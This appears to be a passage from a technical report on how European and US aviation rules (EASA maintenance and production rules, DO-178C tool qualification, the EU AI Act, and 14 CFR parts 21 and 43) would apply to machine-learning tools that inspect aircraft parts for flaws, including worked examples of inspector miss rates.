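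Another clause of M.A.608 offers a better route by allowing "verified equivalents" to the equipment that the manufacturer specifies. EASA interprets this as permitting equipment with machine learning if the organisation shows the approving authority that the equipment detects flaws equally well. A shop could show this by blindly comparing the equipment with the existing method on the same unseen flaws, at equal false-call rates. Large repair shops work under a parallel rule, 145.A.40, which also requires calibration and lets the authority agree to alternative tools.

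### When does an inspection tool need qualification?

Tool qualification provides evidence that people can rely on a tool when nobody otherwise checks its output. DO-178C has long used this idea for software development. Engineers must qualify a tool if they skip or reduce a check because the tool does it, unless they verify the tool's output themselves.

EASA (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI in a paper published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on outputs in a safety-related activity without such verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

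ENIQ instead calls for inspection models to be qualified in every role, even checking, because their results can influence the inspector.

How far apart the two positions are depends on the meaning of "fully" and "independently". A model that marks suspicious areas before the inspector looks has already influenced the inspector, so the inspector's check is not independent. A check of flagged areas alone is not full, because a missed crack lies in an area nobody examines. On a strict reading, EASA's exemption covers only the case in which the inspector examines everything and records a verdict before seeing the model's:

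| ENIQ's role for the model | Is the inspector's check full and independent? | Qualification on a strict reading of EASA's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Yes, if the inspector records a verdict first | May be unnecessary |
| Prompting | Full, but not independent | Necessary |
| Selecting | Neither | Necessary |
| Deciding alone | No check | Necessary, and current maintenance rules do not allow it |

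For ENIQ, the answer is yes in all four rows. The remaining disagreement, about the first row, is over whether a poor checking tool can make an inspection worse than having no tool.

Suppose an inspector working alone misses 10 percent of flaws. A checking model that finds half of those would reduce the combined miss rate to 5 percent. But if the inspector relaxes because a check will follow, the inspector's own miss rate might rise to 15 percent. If the model then finds only a fifth of the missed flaws, the combined miss rate is 12 percent, worse than the original 10 percent. In this example, the model has to find more than a third of the flaws the relaxed inspector misses to improve on the inspector working alone.

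The evidence is mixed. Bertović's participants were no less careful when they expected a colleague to repeat their work, but they were tested in only one session. The radiologists using clot-detection software rejected far fewer of its reports by the second year.

ENIQ's position is safer for critical parts because only testing can show whether a model finds a third of the missed flaws, and that testing is most of the work of qualification. EASA's position suits low-risk parts, where a test could cost more than a second look is worth. EASA warned the conference that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, so it is unlikely to accept a signature as proof of independent verification.

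DO-178C has a limit as a precedent for inspection models. It places the strictest demands on tools that could insert an error into airborne software and lighter ones on tools that could only fail to detect an error. An inspection model can only fail to detect a defect, so copying the precedent would subject it to the lighter demands. But later tests and reviews may still catch a software error, while a turbine disk with a missed crack may go straight back into an engine.

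### EASA's rulemaking and the EU AI Act

EASA has separated its general rules on trustworthy AI from the rules for each part of aviation. Its plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations EASA intends to amend. They include Regulation 748/2012 on aircraft design and production and Regulation 1321/2014 on maintenance, so the changes will eventually affect both factories and repair shops.

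On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and would prevent safety-related systems from learning during use. Developers would instead retrain models offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. Organisations would also have to keep their data sets independent, monitor performance in use and keep traceable records.

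These limits would rule out a blade detector that keeps adapting to new images, such as Wang's. Each repair shop in the thermal example would also have to control and document its retraining as a change. It is less clear how EASA would apply the limit on criticality to a tool on the ground. A model that reads X-rays of turbine disks does not control the aircraft, but a flaw it misses could cause a crash.

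The answer should come with the rules for each aviation domain. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each domain. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference included the 2025 proposal but not the second one. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) presents AI-based tools as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027 and lists support for visual inspection among the maintenance uses.

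In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and accepted comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. This could eventually help a company that wants a robot to accept aircraft panels without an inspector, but a concept paper cannot change the maintenance regulation, so the signature would still be necessary.

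The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to aviation indirectly. Its main requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response, and EASA says the framework in it should also allow AI in aviation domains that Article 108 does not name.

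Broadly, a safety component is a part of a product that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An inspection model in a foundry does not become part of the engine, so it may not fit this definition even though lives depend on its results. EASA can still regulate the model through production and maintenance rules, so the manufacturer should not assume that complying with the AI Act is enough.

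If a company used a model's records of missed or dismissed flaws to rate its inspectors, that function could fall directly under the Act, which lists AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. This is a further reason to keep such records out of staff appraisals.

The dates for these duties have moved. Niestadt (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, and notes that delays in standards had held up the original timetable. Under the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin later. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The change to the aviation regulation is minor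 and leaves the indirect approach in place.

### Factory and repair-shop rules in the United States

The United States has no rule written for learned inspection tools, but several existing rules apply. 14 CFR 21.137 requires a manufacturer's quality system to include procedures for inspecting parts, controlling manufacturing processes, handling nonconforming parts and reporting defective parts that have already left the factory. The manufacturer must also control the equipment it uses to decide whether a part conforms to the approved design, and calibrate it to standards traceable to a standard the FAA accepts.

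A model that accepts or rejects blades would plausibly count as part of that equipment. Calibration works well for the X-ray detector because a company can compare the detector's readings with a metal step wedge of known thickness. There is no comparable national standard for a crack in a cast blade. Even perfect calibration of the detector would not reveal the model's miss rate, so the inspection procedure would have to include the results of a blind trial.

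Section 21.137 also requires manufacturers to keep quality records for at least five years, and at least ten for critical parts. For a learned tool, those records should include the images, scores, threshold and model version, so that if a part cracks in service, the factory can trace why it passed inspection.

A related rule, 14 CFR 21.150, requires production certificate holders to notify the FAA immediately of any change to the quality system that may affect inspection, conformity or airworthiness. Replacing human readers with a model would very likely require notice, and lowering the image resolution or changing the threshold might too. The notice lets the FAA ask questions, but it does not mean the FAA has approved the model's detection rate.

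For repairs, 14 CFR 43.13 requires the test equipment the manufacturer recommends or an equivalent acceptable to the FAA. The European clause on verified equivalents is close to this rule, and Delta made a similar case for its drones by comparing them with the usual inspection. A learned model should be compared with the existing method by crack size, because it could match that method overall but miss the long cracks.

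NAS 410, the US aerospace standard for NDT personnel, corresponds closely to the CEN standard for inspectors. Employers use it to set training, experience and examinations, including eyesight tests. It does not qualify software, and its examinations would be a poor model for software qualification. An examiner can infer much about a candidate from a few test pieces because the candidate also has years of practice and understands what a crack is. If a network reads the same pieces correctly, that is evidence only that it can read those pieces and others sufficiently like them.

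The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and warns against treating AI as if it were a person. For an inspection tool, that warning supports keeping responsibility with the manufacturer and the inspector who signs off the inspection. The roadmap sets a direction for future work and does not specify how well a crack detector must perform.

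US research has so far concentrated on aircraft systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates ways to verify machine learning for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance. The methods for testing a model may carry over to inspection, but the safety cases differ because a collision-avoidance system must respond correctly within seconds, while a factory can hold a suspect blade for a week and test it another way.

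The closest US guidance on acceptance software is AC 21-36, a much older FAA advisory circular, issued in 1993, on quality controls for software that manufacturers use to accept products. Manufacturers should confirm its current status with the FAA before citing it. The circular dates from a time when programmers wrote such software line by line. Controlling versions and checking software before use still suit a frozen model, but these practices would need to be combined with a blind trial, a false-call limit and a list of the conditions in which the model may be used.
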